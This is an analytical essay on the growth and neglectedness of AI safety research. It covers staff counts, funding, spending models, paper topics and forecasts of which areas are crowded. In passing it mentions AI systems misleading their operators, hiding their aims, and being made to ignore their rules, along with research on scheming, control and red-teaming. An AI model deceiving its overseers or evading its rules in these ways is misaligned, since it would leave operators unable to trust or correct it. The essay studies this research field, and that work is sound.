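A researcher who privately worries about AI may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues don't. If they all do the same, nobody learns how common the worry is. Suppose all ten members of a department are worried. One will speak regardless of what the others do, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the second person also waits until two others have spoken, the first speaks alone and everyone else stays silent, although all ten are just as worried as before.

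An open letter can break this kind of silence by publishing many names at once. The Center for AI Safety tried to do this with its 2023 statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The statement doesn't seem to have changed private estimates of the risk, since the median in AI Impacts' survey later that year was the same as in 2016. We would expect this if the statement mainly encouraged people to say what they already thought, but also if it had no effect. To tell the difference, someone would have to survey researchers before and after a letter, asking both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

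Open letters have been less effective at changing what companies do. Roytburg and Miller note that scientists have repeatedly published letters about the dangers of unconstrained development, while the largest companies have carried on with few checks. Advocates still use open letters, and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, too late to have contributed to the surge in safety papers between 2023 and 2024.

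### Grants and jobs

Myers (2019) studied how much money it takes to make scientists change direction, using competitions in which the NIH set aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. He first asked whether winners did work they would not have done otherwise. Winners may be better scientists than losers, so he compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

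Myers then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic of each competition, and looked at who entered. If scientists enter a distant competition only when the prize is large, the size of the prize shows how much money they need to make the move. He estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million before changing the content of her research by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. No common type of NIH grant pays that much. According to a draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

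Grant size mattered much less than how familiar the topic was. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the grant's topic had about 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. Targeted grants could still be good value. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the published version of the research, found that they attracted more productive scientists, which might more than cover the extra cost.

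At these prices, paying a whole field to change topics would be very expensive. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. At $4 million each, that would pay for about 50 scientists to change the direction of their research by 30%. It would probably cost much less to get machine learning researchers to change topics, because an experiment on a language model can be quick and needs no new laboratory, while a biologist may need years to get publishable results from a new project. But machine learning researchers may well prefer familiar topics too, which would lead them towards the parts of safety most like their current work.

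Well-paid jobs also attract people, even without grants from funders who care about safety. An average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so a student has a strong reason to choose a subject that AI companies hire for.

### New students

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. The study of dead scientists is named after this idea but only partly supports it. Most people who entered a subfield after a death were already established in other fields, and scientists publishing for the first time wrote only about 1% of the papers there. Azoulay and colleagues add that earlier research found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas.

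Machine learning is growing so quickly that newcomers can change the field without replacing established researchers. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro examined accepted 10,736 papers in 2023 and 14,513 in 2024. Suppose established researchers wrote as many papers in 2024 as in 2023, with the same 1.5% on safety, and newcomers wrote the rest. Newcomers could then have produced the whole increase in safety research by devoting about 11% of their papers to it, without any established researcher changing subject.

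Students want to work on safety. Saphra told Transformer that it was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Students can also influence their supervisors. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some language researchers into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its answers.

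Roytburg and Miller found that 20,690 people had written safety or ethics papers, but only 22% of them had written more than one. The rest could be students starting a career in the subject or researchers from other fields who soon returned to their usual work. The existing figures don't separate these groups, but checking the publication histories of people who wrote safety papers in 2024 would show how many were new to research and how many had moved from other subjects.

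### Experience of more capable models

Researchers may also become concerned after seeing what AI systems do. In 2015, the claim that a machine might mislead its operators rested mostly on theory. A researcher who sees a language model do this can accept the claim without having to trust a philosopher or a famous colleague.

The first chat models don't seem to have had this effect on views about extinction by the time of the 2023 survey. If the higher median in the December 2024 survey reflects a real change, using the models in their own work may change people's beliefs over several years. But capable models can also attract researchers without worrying them, by giving them something new to study.

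### A separate system of publication

Frickel and Gross's theory implies that a movement should seek sustained contact with potential recruits, but part of the safety community did nearly the opposite. Transformer describes a parallel system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the community. Many post their findings on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in improving their reasoning, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. People must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and a job in alignment isn't enough.

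In 2023, David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write conference papers, and were too busy and didn't want to write them. Many also wanted to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time for people who expect human-level AI within a few years.

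This habit could slow the spread of concern, because mainstream researchers are less likely to come across work that appears only on a forum, and more likely to doubt it when they do, since it hasn't passed peer review. LessWrong also hosts posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", which doesn't help its credibility, and Krueger wrote that some established academics had concluded that its users were both very confident and very ignorant. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and rediscover existing methods. AI companies created another barrier around 2022, when they began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that the company's review process affected which projects people were willing to start.

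Studies of the safety community's culture and networks also describe it as inward-looking. According to Silva and Oduro's summary of a 2023 study, Ahmed and colleagues call safety researchers an "epistemic community", held together by a shared commitment to preventing catastrophe, shared methods and overlapping sources of money. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among 4,564 authors with at least two papers on safety or ethics, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two subjects. Even chains of up to five collaborations connected only 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

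They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two groups, and concluded that contact between them depends on a few people. But with random labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network rather than from a split between safety and ethics. The study can't show how isolated safety researchers are from the rest of machine learning, because it included only papers on safety or ethics. It also left out people who publish only on forums, who may be the most isolated.

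The separate system evidently didn't prevent safety research from spreading, since conference papers surged while that system was flourishing. It may have delayed the surge, but it may also have helped by training people and working out ideas faster than universities could. To find out, researchers could take ideas that first appeared on the forums and compare those that were soon written up for a conference with those that weren't. If the first group attracted much more work from outsiders, the community's publishing habits probably held back the rest.

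### Why safety papers multiplied after 2023

Safety's share of papers at the ten conferences grew most sharply between 2023 and 2024. Silva and Oduro note that this fits accounts that date the institutional rise of AI safety to 2023, but they don't test what caused it. Three explanations are plausible, and each predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
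|---|---|
| Persuasion | Researchers become more worried before they change what they publish, and their papers address the risks that worry them |
| Chat models that are easy to study | Papers about language models multiply, but safety's share of those papers stays about the same |
| Money | Growth is greatest among people with new grants or jobs, and many return to other subjects when the money ends |

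ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the extinction statement in May 2023. Most papers presented in 2024 must have been written during 2023 or early 2024, so either event could have influenced them, and the dates alone can't show which did.

The surveys show no rise in concern about extinction before the surge, which contradicts the first part of the persuasion explanation's prediction. Many of the safety papers also show little sign of the worries that advocates tried to spread. In 37% of the safety papers, the abstract mentions no harm of any kind. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers from 2020 to 2025 were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or "control", which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to. The evidence from the papers is suggestive at best, because a researcher who fears a deceptive AI might reasonably study interpretability,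 the largest topic with 761 papers, or leave her fears out of the abstract to please reviewers.

The subjects of the papers fit the second explanation better. Over the six years, safety research moved away from understanding models and towards attacking and constraining language models. There were 422 papers on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its failures, and 398 on training models to behave as intended. Both topics are close to what people who train or test language models already do, and Myers's results suggest that scientists move to topics close to their existing work. The work also suits quick experiments, as 93.8% of safety papers use automated measurements and only 1.1% include studies of people.

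Yet researchers in AI ethics had the same models, and their share of papers barely changed overall and fell to 4.2% at the machine learning and language conferences by 2025. So the arrival of chat models can't be the whole explanation. Something also made safety questions more attractive than ethical ones. It could have been convenience, since ethics papers rely less on automated measurements and study people about ten times as often, or it could have been money or persuasion. The share of language-model papers that concern safety would be decisive. If it rose sharply in 2024, the popularity of language models can't account for the surge.

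Grants from the safety community's own funders probably explain only a small part of the surge, since most safety papers have no known link to the community. Much of Coefficient Giving's $205 million would also have arrived too late to affect papers presented in 2024. The prospect of a well-paid job is harder to rule out, because a student can choose a topic for that reason without appearing on a list of grant recipients. If money was the main cause, and grants work as they do in biomedicine, many recipients should return to other subjects around 2028 or 2029.

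Whether concern would have spread without the early advocates depends on which explanation is right. If persuasion caused the surge, the advocates were probably essential. If money caused it, they may still have been essential, but for persuading donors rather than researchers. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on donors who worry about advanced AI, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. Companies might have paid researchers to work on safety even without the advocates, since a business may want its products to behave well whatever it thinks about extinction.

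If chat models caused the surge, much of the research would probably have happened without the safety advocates, perhaps under the name of security or robustness. Chinese output offers some support for this, since it grew several times as fast as American output on the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition, although the safety community is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. But Chinese researchers can read the community's papers without meeting its members, and the broad definition includes much work that the advocates never promoted.

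Even then, the advocates could have influenced which questions people asked once the models arrived. Scalable oversight, one of the problems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out in 2016, was the main subject of 113 papers between 2020 and 2025. Without the advocates, someone would surely still have studied how to make a chatbot ignore its rules, because anyone can try it and see the result. It is less clear that mainstream researchers would have studied AI systems that hide their aims. Despite years of encouragement from the advocates, only 14 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming or deception.

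## How neglected AI safety is now

AI safety is less neglected than it was in 2016, but how much less depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a town's fire brigade grows from 10 firefighters to 20 while the number of buildings grows from 1,000 to 4,000, and that 100 firefighters would be worth paying for. The brigade has doubled, but the number of firefighters per building has halved, and the town has only a fifth of the firefighters it should have.

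We can measure how neglected AI safety is in three ways. The first is the field's absolute size, meaning the number of people who work on it or the money they spend. The second is its size relative to capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more capable. The third is its size relative to need, meaning the amount of work that the risk would justify.

### Counting the people

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 people working full-time, with about 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the total at about 1,100, with about 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work.

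McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety, then used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to make what he calls "an intuitive guess" at how many people in each work on safety. His count covers only known safety organisations, so it leaves out people such as a language researcher who spends half her time on alignment, or a full-time safety researcher whose department doesn't call its work AI safety. It does include some people whose work is only partly about severe risks. McAleese counted 25 full-time equivalents at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them study the most advanced AI.

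McAleese's figures for past years have risen with each update. In 2022 he thought there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and by 2025 he thought there had been more than 100. One reader inferred that McAleese keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, and that he is probably missing many now. The reader suggested that the current count was 50–100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But McAleese had also changed his method. He used to assume that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily, but he now assumes that it has had its present size since it opened. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, long before it had close to that many. Some of the upward revision comes from this assumption, so the undercount may be smaller than the reader thought.

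The same assumption makes the field's growth look slower than it is. McAleese estimates that technical FTEs have grown by 21% a year since 2010. His list of organisations implies 386 technical FTEs in 2022 and growth of only 16% a year since then. Starting from his original 2022 figure of 300 gives 26% a year, which is probably too high because that count missed some organisations he later found. The true rate since 2022 is probably between the two. For non-technical work he gives about 30% a year, but he fitted a straight line to those figures. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage falls as the field grows.

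Other estimates range from almost nobody to several thousand. The 80,000 Hours figure of a few thousand covers a wider group than the staff of safety organisations. *PSA*, a June 2026 post by two people who work on AI safety, claims that almost nobody is working directly on how to align superintelligent systems. It lists the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, a newly announced organisation called Sequent and some scattered individuals. By this account, most of the community does indirect work, such as testing what models can do or advising governments. Someone who replied largely agreed about who is doing what but counted more of it as direct alignment work, putting the number of people at a few hundred, because methods for supervising today's models may well carry over to later ones.

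Public attention is a poor guide to these numbers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes how easy it is to assume from afar that plenty of people work on the problem, since everyone online seems to be worrying about it.

### Academics whose work overlaps with safety

Staff pages are little help in counting academics who would never call themselves safety researchers but whose work may be useful for safety anyway. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, built a model in 2020 to estimate how much they contribute. He started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. The fraction of their work that would help to control extremely advanced systems is

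SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, such as making existing systems reliable
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with extremely advanced systems

SL appears in both terms, so the formula simplifies to SL × (C × CS + S), and the whole academic contribution is proportional to SL. Anyone who thinks that nothing we learn from present systems will carry over would set SL to zero, which makes the contribution zero however many academics there are.

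Leech then assumed that a unit of this academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem. As an example with invented numbers, if 90,000 academics did 80% of their work on capabilities and 5% on short-term safety, and both overlaps were 10%, SR would be 1.3%, equivalent to 1,170 people. After the discount, they would contribute as much as 234 dedicated researchers. Leech cited a review of the safety literature that covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019, so on these numbers the academics would contribute about twice as much as the dedicated researchers. Leech himself concluded only that academics contributed at least something of the same order as the dedicated researchers, and he warned readers not to trust his averages.

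Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, gave Leech's conclusion about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else rarely help with its core problems. He estimated that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a much larger discount than Leech's. With the invented numbers above, the 110 dedicated researchers do only 32% of the work at Leech's discount. Raising their share to 70% would require a discount of about 96%, at which 25 academics, rather than five, match one dedicated researcher.

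Shlegeris also questioned Leech's examples. Leech had listed nine useful ideas that academics produced over about two decades, then mentioned two from the safety community in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just those he had come across. Counting researchers is weak evidence of how neglected safety is, since a few ideas may account for most of a field's value.

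Rohin Shah objected that overlap with academic research doesn't show that AI safety isn't neglected, because almost any problem has a large related academic field. For example, many academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on whether animals can suffer, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. Shah agreed with Leech that outsiders would do much more safety work in the future, though he thought it might come from companies rather than universities. He explained that when he had argued that other people would do the work, he meant future work, not what they were already doing.

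That prediction has held up fairly well. Most of the recent growth in safety papers at the main conferences has come from authors with no known link to the safety community. In a 2024 reply to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that safety research had grown faster in universities than in the new organisations. If so, his count of 1,100 misses much of the growth. But another participant in the discussion of Leech's model expected academic work to need a larger discount over time, because machine learning branches into more topics as it grows and a smaller share of its progress falls near alignment. This would change if alignment became one of the field's own priorities, and the conference figures suggest that this has begun to happen.

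### Safety's share of staff, computing power and money

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that the leading AI companies would not tell her how many people they employed to work on safety. She asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to find out. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies have more than 11,000 employees in total, so about 3% of their staff work on safety. The share of research staff who work on safety must be higher, because the 11,000 include lawyers, salespeople and others who don't do research.

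Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, and some fellows on temporary contracts. McAleese counted only 105 full-time equivalents at the same companies. If all 373 people Glass.ai counted belonged in his total, it would rise from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered its own. Anthropic said that 119, its share of the 373, "materially understates" the number of people who reduce risks from advanced AI, because all its key teams work on safety. This may be partly right, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could reasonably count as either a safety researcher or a product developer. Without figures from the companies, outsiders can't check how many such people there are.

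Anthropic employs about a third of the safety staff that Glass.ai found. Some people in the safety community think Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. The headcounts can't confirm this because they don't measure skill. If this is true, safety work that isn't useful to Anthropic could be more neglected than it appears from the totals.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure, because AI systems now do some of the research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, therefore includes how labs allocate computing power among three things the public should be able to track. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). For research that AI systems carried out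 themselves, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities research if it helped safety and capabilities equally. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, but within a year it had dissolved the team it announced with that promise.

Anthropic also had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If 12% of them worked on safety, that would be 3,600 agents at a single company, more than three times the number of people in McAleese's entire count. A count of people could soon leave out most safety work, although there is no accepted way to convert an agent's work into that of a full-time researcher, and the calculation assumes that safety's share of agents is the same as its share of computing power.

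It is harder to tell whether safety research is growing faster or slower than capabilities research. A reader of McAleese's post compared his figures with data on capabilities researchers, whose numbers seemed to be growing by 30–40% a year. If they grow by 35% a year and technical safety staff by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities staff falls by about a tenth each year and halves in a little over six years. But with growth of 30% for capabilities and 26% for safety, both of which are plausible, the ratio falls by only 3% a year. Safety's share of conference papers has risen every year since 2020, but papers may make safety's position look better than it is, because companies leave much of their capabilities research unpublished.

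The spending figures are the least reliable. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million but gives no source. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) That is about $91,000 for each of McAleese's 1,100 FTEs, which would have to cover salaries, offices and computing power. This is implausibly low for a field that competes with AI companies for staff. Linch's estimate for 2022 was already about $300 million, and Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024. The $100 million probably covers only some philanthropic grants.

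Governments also contribute to AI safety, and their staff numbers measure that contribution better than the funding estimates do. McAleese lists 75 full-time-equivalent staff at the British institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American centre, which together make up about 12% of the field. The British institute employs more technical safety researchers than any other organisation he counted.

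All these sums are tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that technology companies invest in data centres and other AI infrastructure. Even $1 billion a year of worldwide safety spending, several times what these estimates suggest, would be less than 1% of that investment. This comparison makes safety look somewhat more neglected than it is, because most data centres also serve paying customers and some of their capacity goes to safety research. A fairer measure is safety's share of the computing power used for research, which was 6% at Anthropic.

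### How much work the risk would justify

A small share of AI research could be enough for safety if the risk were slight or easy to deal with. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, which Impatient_Longtermist summarises, the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated how much the United States should spend.

Jones's estimate starts from the value of a statistical life, which American policymakers put at around $10 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life. It comes from what people will pay to make a small risk smaller. At this value, a person would pay

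$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000

to avoid a 1% chance of death. If a hundred people each paid this amount, they would spend $10 million in total and, on average, save one of their lives. An AI catastrophe that had a 1% chance of killing everyone would give each American the same reason to pay.

Jones concludes that the United States should spend between 1% and 8% of its national income each year on reducing the risk. The summary converts this to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion, though 8% would be closer to $2.3 trillion if 1% is $290 billion. Jones still finds that massive spending is justified in a version he calls selfish, which counts only people alive today.

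A 1% risk is not an extreme assumption. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Even Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI will be easy to control, think there is roughly a 1% chance of a catastrophic AI takeover, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

How much of the risk the money would remove matters more. The $100,000 is what a person would pay to remove a 1% risk completely. If spending removes only a share *s* of the risk, each person should pay only *s* × $100,000. A ten-year programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 to each American, or $1,000 a year, which comes to $340 billion a year for 340 million people. This rough calculation is much simpler than Jones's model, but it gives a figure near the bottom of his range. If the programme removed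 only a thousandth of the risk, it would be worth $3.4 billion a year, still about ten times Linch's estimate of what the whole world spent in 2022. So the claim that the world spends too little holds even for someone quite pessimistic about what safety research can do, though not for someone who thinks more money would achieve nothing at all.

A reader of the summary objected that the same money would save far more lives elsewhere. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in the developing world for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones wanted a result policymakers would take seriously, not to find the best cause in the world, so he used the standard method of American government agencies, which counts only American lives.

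The objection also compares an actual cost with a maximum price. Saving a life through these charities costs $5,000, while $10 million is the most that an American policymaker should be willing to pay to save one. The cost of saving a life through AI safety could be far below that maximum. Spending $1 billion on safety would match the charities if it prevented 200,000 deaths on average. If extinction would kill eight billion people, that means lowering the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9975%. Nobody knows whether a billion dollars would achieve this, but it isn't absurd to think it would.

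The objection is much stronger against the full amount that Jones recommends. If the United States spent until the last life saved cost $10 million, a donor who valued all lives equally would have switched to other causes long before then, at least while the charities could still use the money well. Jones's estimate is therefore a reason for a government to spend more, but not a reason for a private donor to choose AI safety over malaria nets.

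Another way to judge how many people AI safety needs is to count those who worked on similar problems. In the discussion of McAleese's post, one participant suggested that about 2,000 researchers worked on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and 3,000 on the Human Genome Project, and concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. By that standard, AI safety is too small by a factor of two or three, rather than hundreds or thousands. The participant got the numbers from a search with ChatGPT and admitted that the answer depends on the choice of examples, since the Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation needed only Newton. Another participant replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. 80,000 Hours compares AI with climate change and thinks that far fewer people work on AI's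 most serious risks than the scale of the coming changes would warrant.

The two approaches differ so much partly because they measure different things. Jones asks how much a reduction in risk would be worth, while the examples concern how many people could usefully work on a problem at once. A rich country might be willing to pay $300 billion for a solution and still find only 3,000 people able to work on it.

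Some observers judge the work by its quality instead. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think-tank that campaigns on AI risk, published grades that seven experts had given to nine AI companies. According to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, the best overall grade was C+, and the report called the companies' efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate". That verdict is about results more than resources, since a company with a thousand safety researchers would deserve it too if none of them knew how to solve the problem.

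### Which measure the argument needs

The argument that further safety work has lost value depends on the safety field's absolute size. By McAleese's figures, one more person would have enlarged the field by 0.25% in 2022 but by only 0.09% in 2025. This holds regardless of how capabilities research has changed or whether the safety field is still too small.

The size of safety research relative to capabilities research also matters, though less directly, because some safety work has to keep up with capabilities. Researchers need to discover a general method for supervising AI systems only once, but companies must test every new model for dangerous abilities. If capabilities research grows faster than safety research, testers fall behind even as their numbers rise. Another tester may then be worth more, because there are more untested models and more harm to prevent. In the framework's terms,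 importance may rise by more than neglectedness falls.

Whether AI safety should keep growing depends on its size relative to the need. By McAleese's counts, the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, but it may well have shrunk relative to capabilities research over the same period. Even if the world now spends $1 billion a year on AI safety, the lowest figure in Jones's range is $290 billion a year for the United States alone.

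## Whether mainstream safety work addresses the same risks

The third premise is that the people already working on safety address the same risks as an additional person would. If a city hires 400 doctors and nearly all are dermatologists, one more heart surgeon is still worth almost as much as before. The most direct way to check this premise is to look at what safety researchers publish.

### What the papers are about

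Silva and Oduro gave each of the 2,182 safety papers in their conference count one main topic:

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study how a model's internal activity produces its answers | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its failures | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make a model withstand deliberately misleading inputs | 127 |
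| Safeguards | Build filters and other barriers around a model | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise a system when people can't check everything it does | 113 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Test for harmful or unreliable answers | 91 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the theory of goals and decisions | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether a model hides its aims | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 11 |
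| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it tries | 2 |
| Biorisk | Study how models could help people make biological weapons | 1 |
| All other topics | | 81 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the papers. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biorisk make up 1.3%, although advocates of AI safety usually have such dangers in mind when they explain why the field matters. Silva and Oduro, who criticise the field from outside, found this surprising, and many people inside the field have much the same complaint.

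The exact number depends on how we classify the papers. For example, a paper on finding signs of lying inside a model might count as interpretability. We could also add the 18 papers on monitoring and the 3 on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. That would raise the total for the rarer topics from 28 to 49, still only 2.2% of the papers.

### Preprints and general methods

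The table understates the work on the rarer topics, much of which may appear in places Silva and Oduro left out. They excluded preprints, workshops, company reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous abilities would naturally go. Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which they cite, came out as a preprint. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) catalogues 40 standard tests for the safety of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions.

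For someone deciding whether to work on control, a preprint matters as much as a conference paper, since its authors may already have used the best idea. But if most of these preprints come from the established safety organisations, mainstream researchers haven't yet moved into the topic, and the surge in conference papers is no reason to think control has become crowded. Counting preprints and company reports by topic and authors' employers would help settle this.

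General methods could also serve the rarer aims. A tool for reading a model's internal activity might reveal that the model is hiding something, even if the tool's inventors only wanted to explain how the model does arithmetic. Because there are so many papers on the general topics, their combined contribution could be large. Suppose a paper on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training does only 4% as much for the rarer aims as a paper written for them, which is roughly the ratio that Shlegeris's estimate implied for academic work. The 1,581 papers on those three topics would then contribute as much as 63 papers on the rarer aims, more than twice the 28 that Silva and Oduro found.

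This sum is valid only if enough general work can replace specific work, which isn't always true. For example, however much general research there is on interpretability, somebody still has to test whether a given tool catches a model that is trying to mislead its operators.

### Which areas have filled up

In 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, published a table on the AI Alignment Forum that we can use to compare the growth of different research areas with his forecasts. He gave each of ten areas a score out of ten for how much it helps with "existential safety", meaning preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and forecast the same for 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

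| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
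| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability for the effects of AI | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch's neglect score for preference learning, in which a system learns what people want, fell from 5 to 1 in five years. He expected it to reach 0 because advertisers and other businesses need such systems. He expected the score for agent foundations to fall only from 9 to 7. About half the world's progress in that area came from MIRI, which had a small staff, and universities showed little sign of taking it up.

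He also gave preference learning a low score for helpfulness. This research usually tries to make one system do what one person or institution wants, and he thought the greater danger came from many systems and institutions interacting. Two fishing companies could each have an AI system that follows its owner's wishes perfectly, and together the systems could still deplete the fish stocks. He also feared that progress in alignment would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to agree on treaties. Many alignment researchers would dispute this assessment, since a system that ignores its operators' wishes seems dangerous however well institutions cooperate.

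Agent foundations appealed to him partly because small risks add up when society relies on huge numbers of automated decisions. To be 55% sure that a million operations will all avoid some disaster, we must be about 99.99994% sure of each one, because 0.9999994 to the millionth power is about 0.55. Testing a system a thousand times can't give that much confidence, so he wanted a better theory of how agents make decisions.

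The conference papers fit the forecast so far. Silva and Oduro's figures imply that papers on interpretability and monitoring rose from about 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, while papers on agent foundations went from about 6 to about 8. Work on accountability has also stayed fairly small. Over the six years, Silva and Oduro classed 194 papers on accountability and transparency and 178 on auditing as ethics, and 13 more on auditing as safety.

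Paper counts can't fully test the forecast, because Critch based some of the neglect scores on how much work he thought an area deserved. If he had considered only absolute size, he would have given human–robot interaction about 4, 3 and 2 for the three years, each a point lower than the score he gave.

We can multiply helpfulness by neglect to estimate crudely how attractive each area is to a newcomer, though Critch didn't do this and his scores may not be precise enough for it. Interpretability falls from 48 in 2020 to 16 in 2030, while agent foundations falls from 24 to 21. The better choice therefore changes from interpretability to agent foundations within ten years, although Critch considered interpretability far more helpful throughout. The method fails at the extremes, since a neglect score of 0 makes an area look worthless to a newcomer however helpful it is.

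### Safetywashing

Even within a crowded topic, work called safety research may do little for safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. They worried that a company could train a larger model, score higher on popular safety benchmarks, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety research.

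They used 26 chat models to test how easily this could happen. They collected the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capabilities score.

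They then ranked the models by this score and, separately, by their results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. The correlation between two rankings is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with the score is that high or higher is hard to distinguish from a capability test.

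| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages; used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
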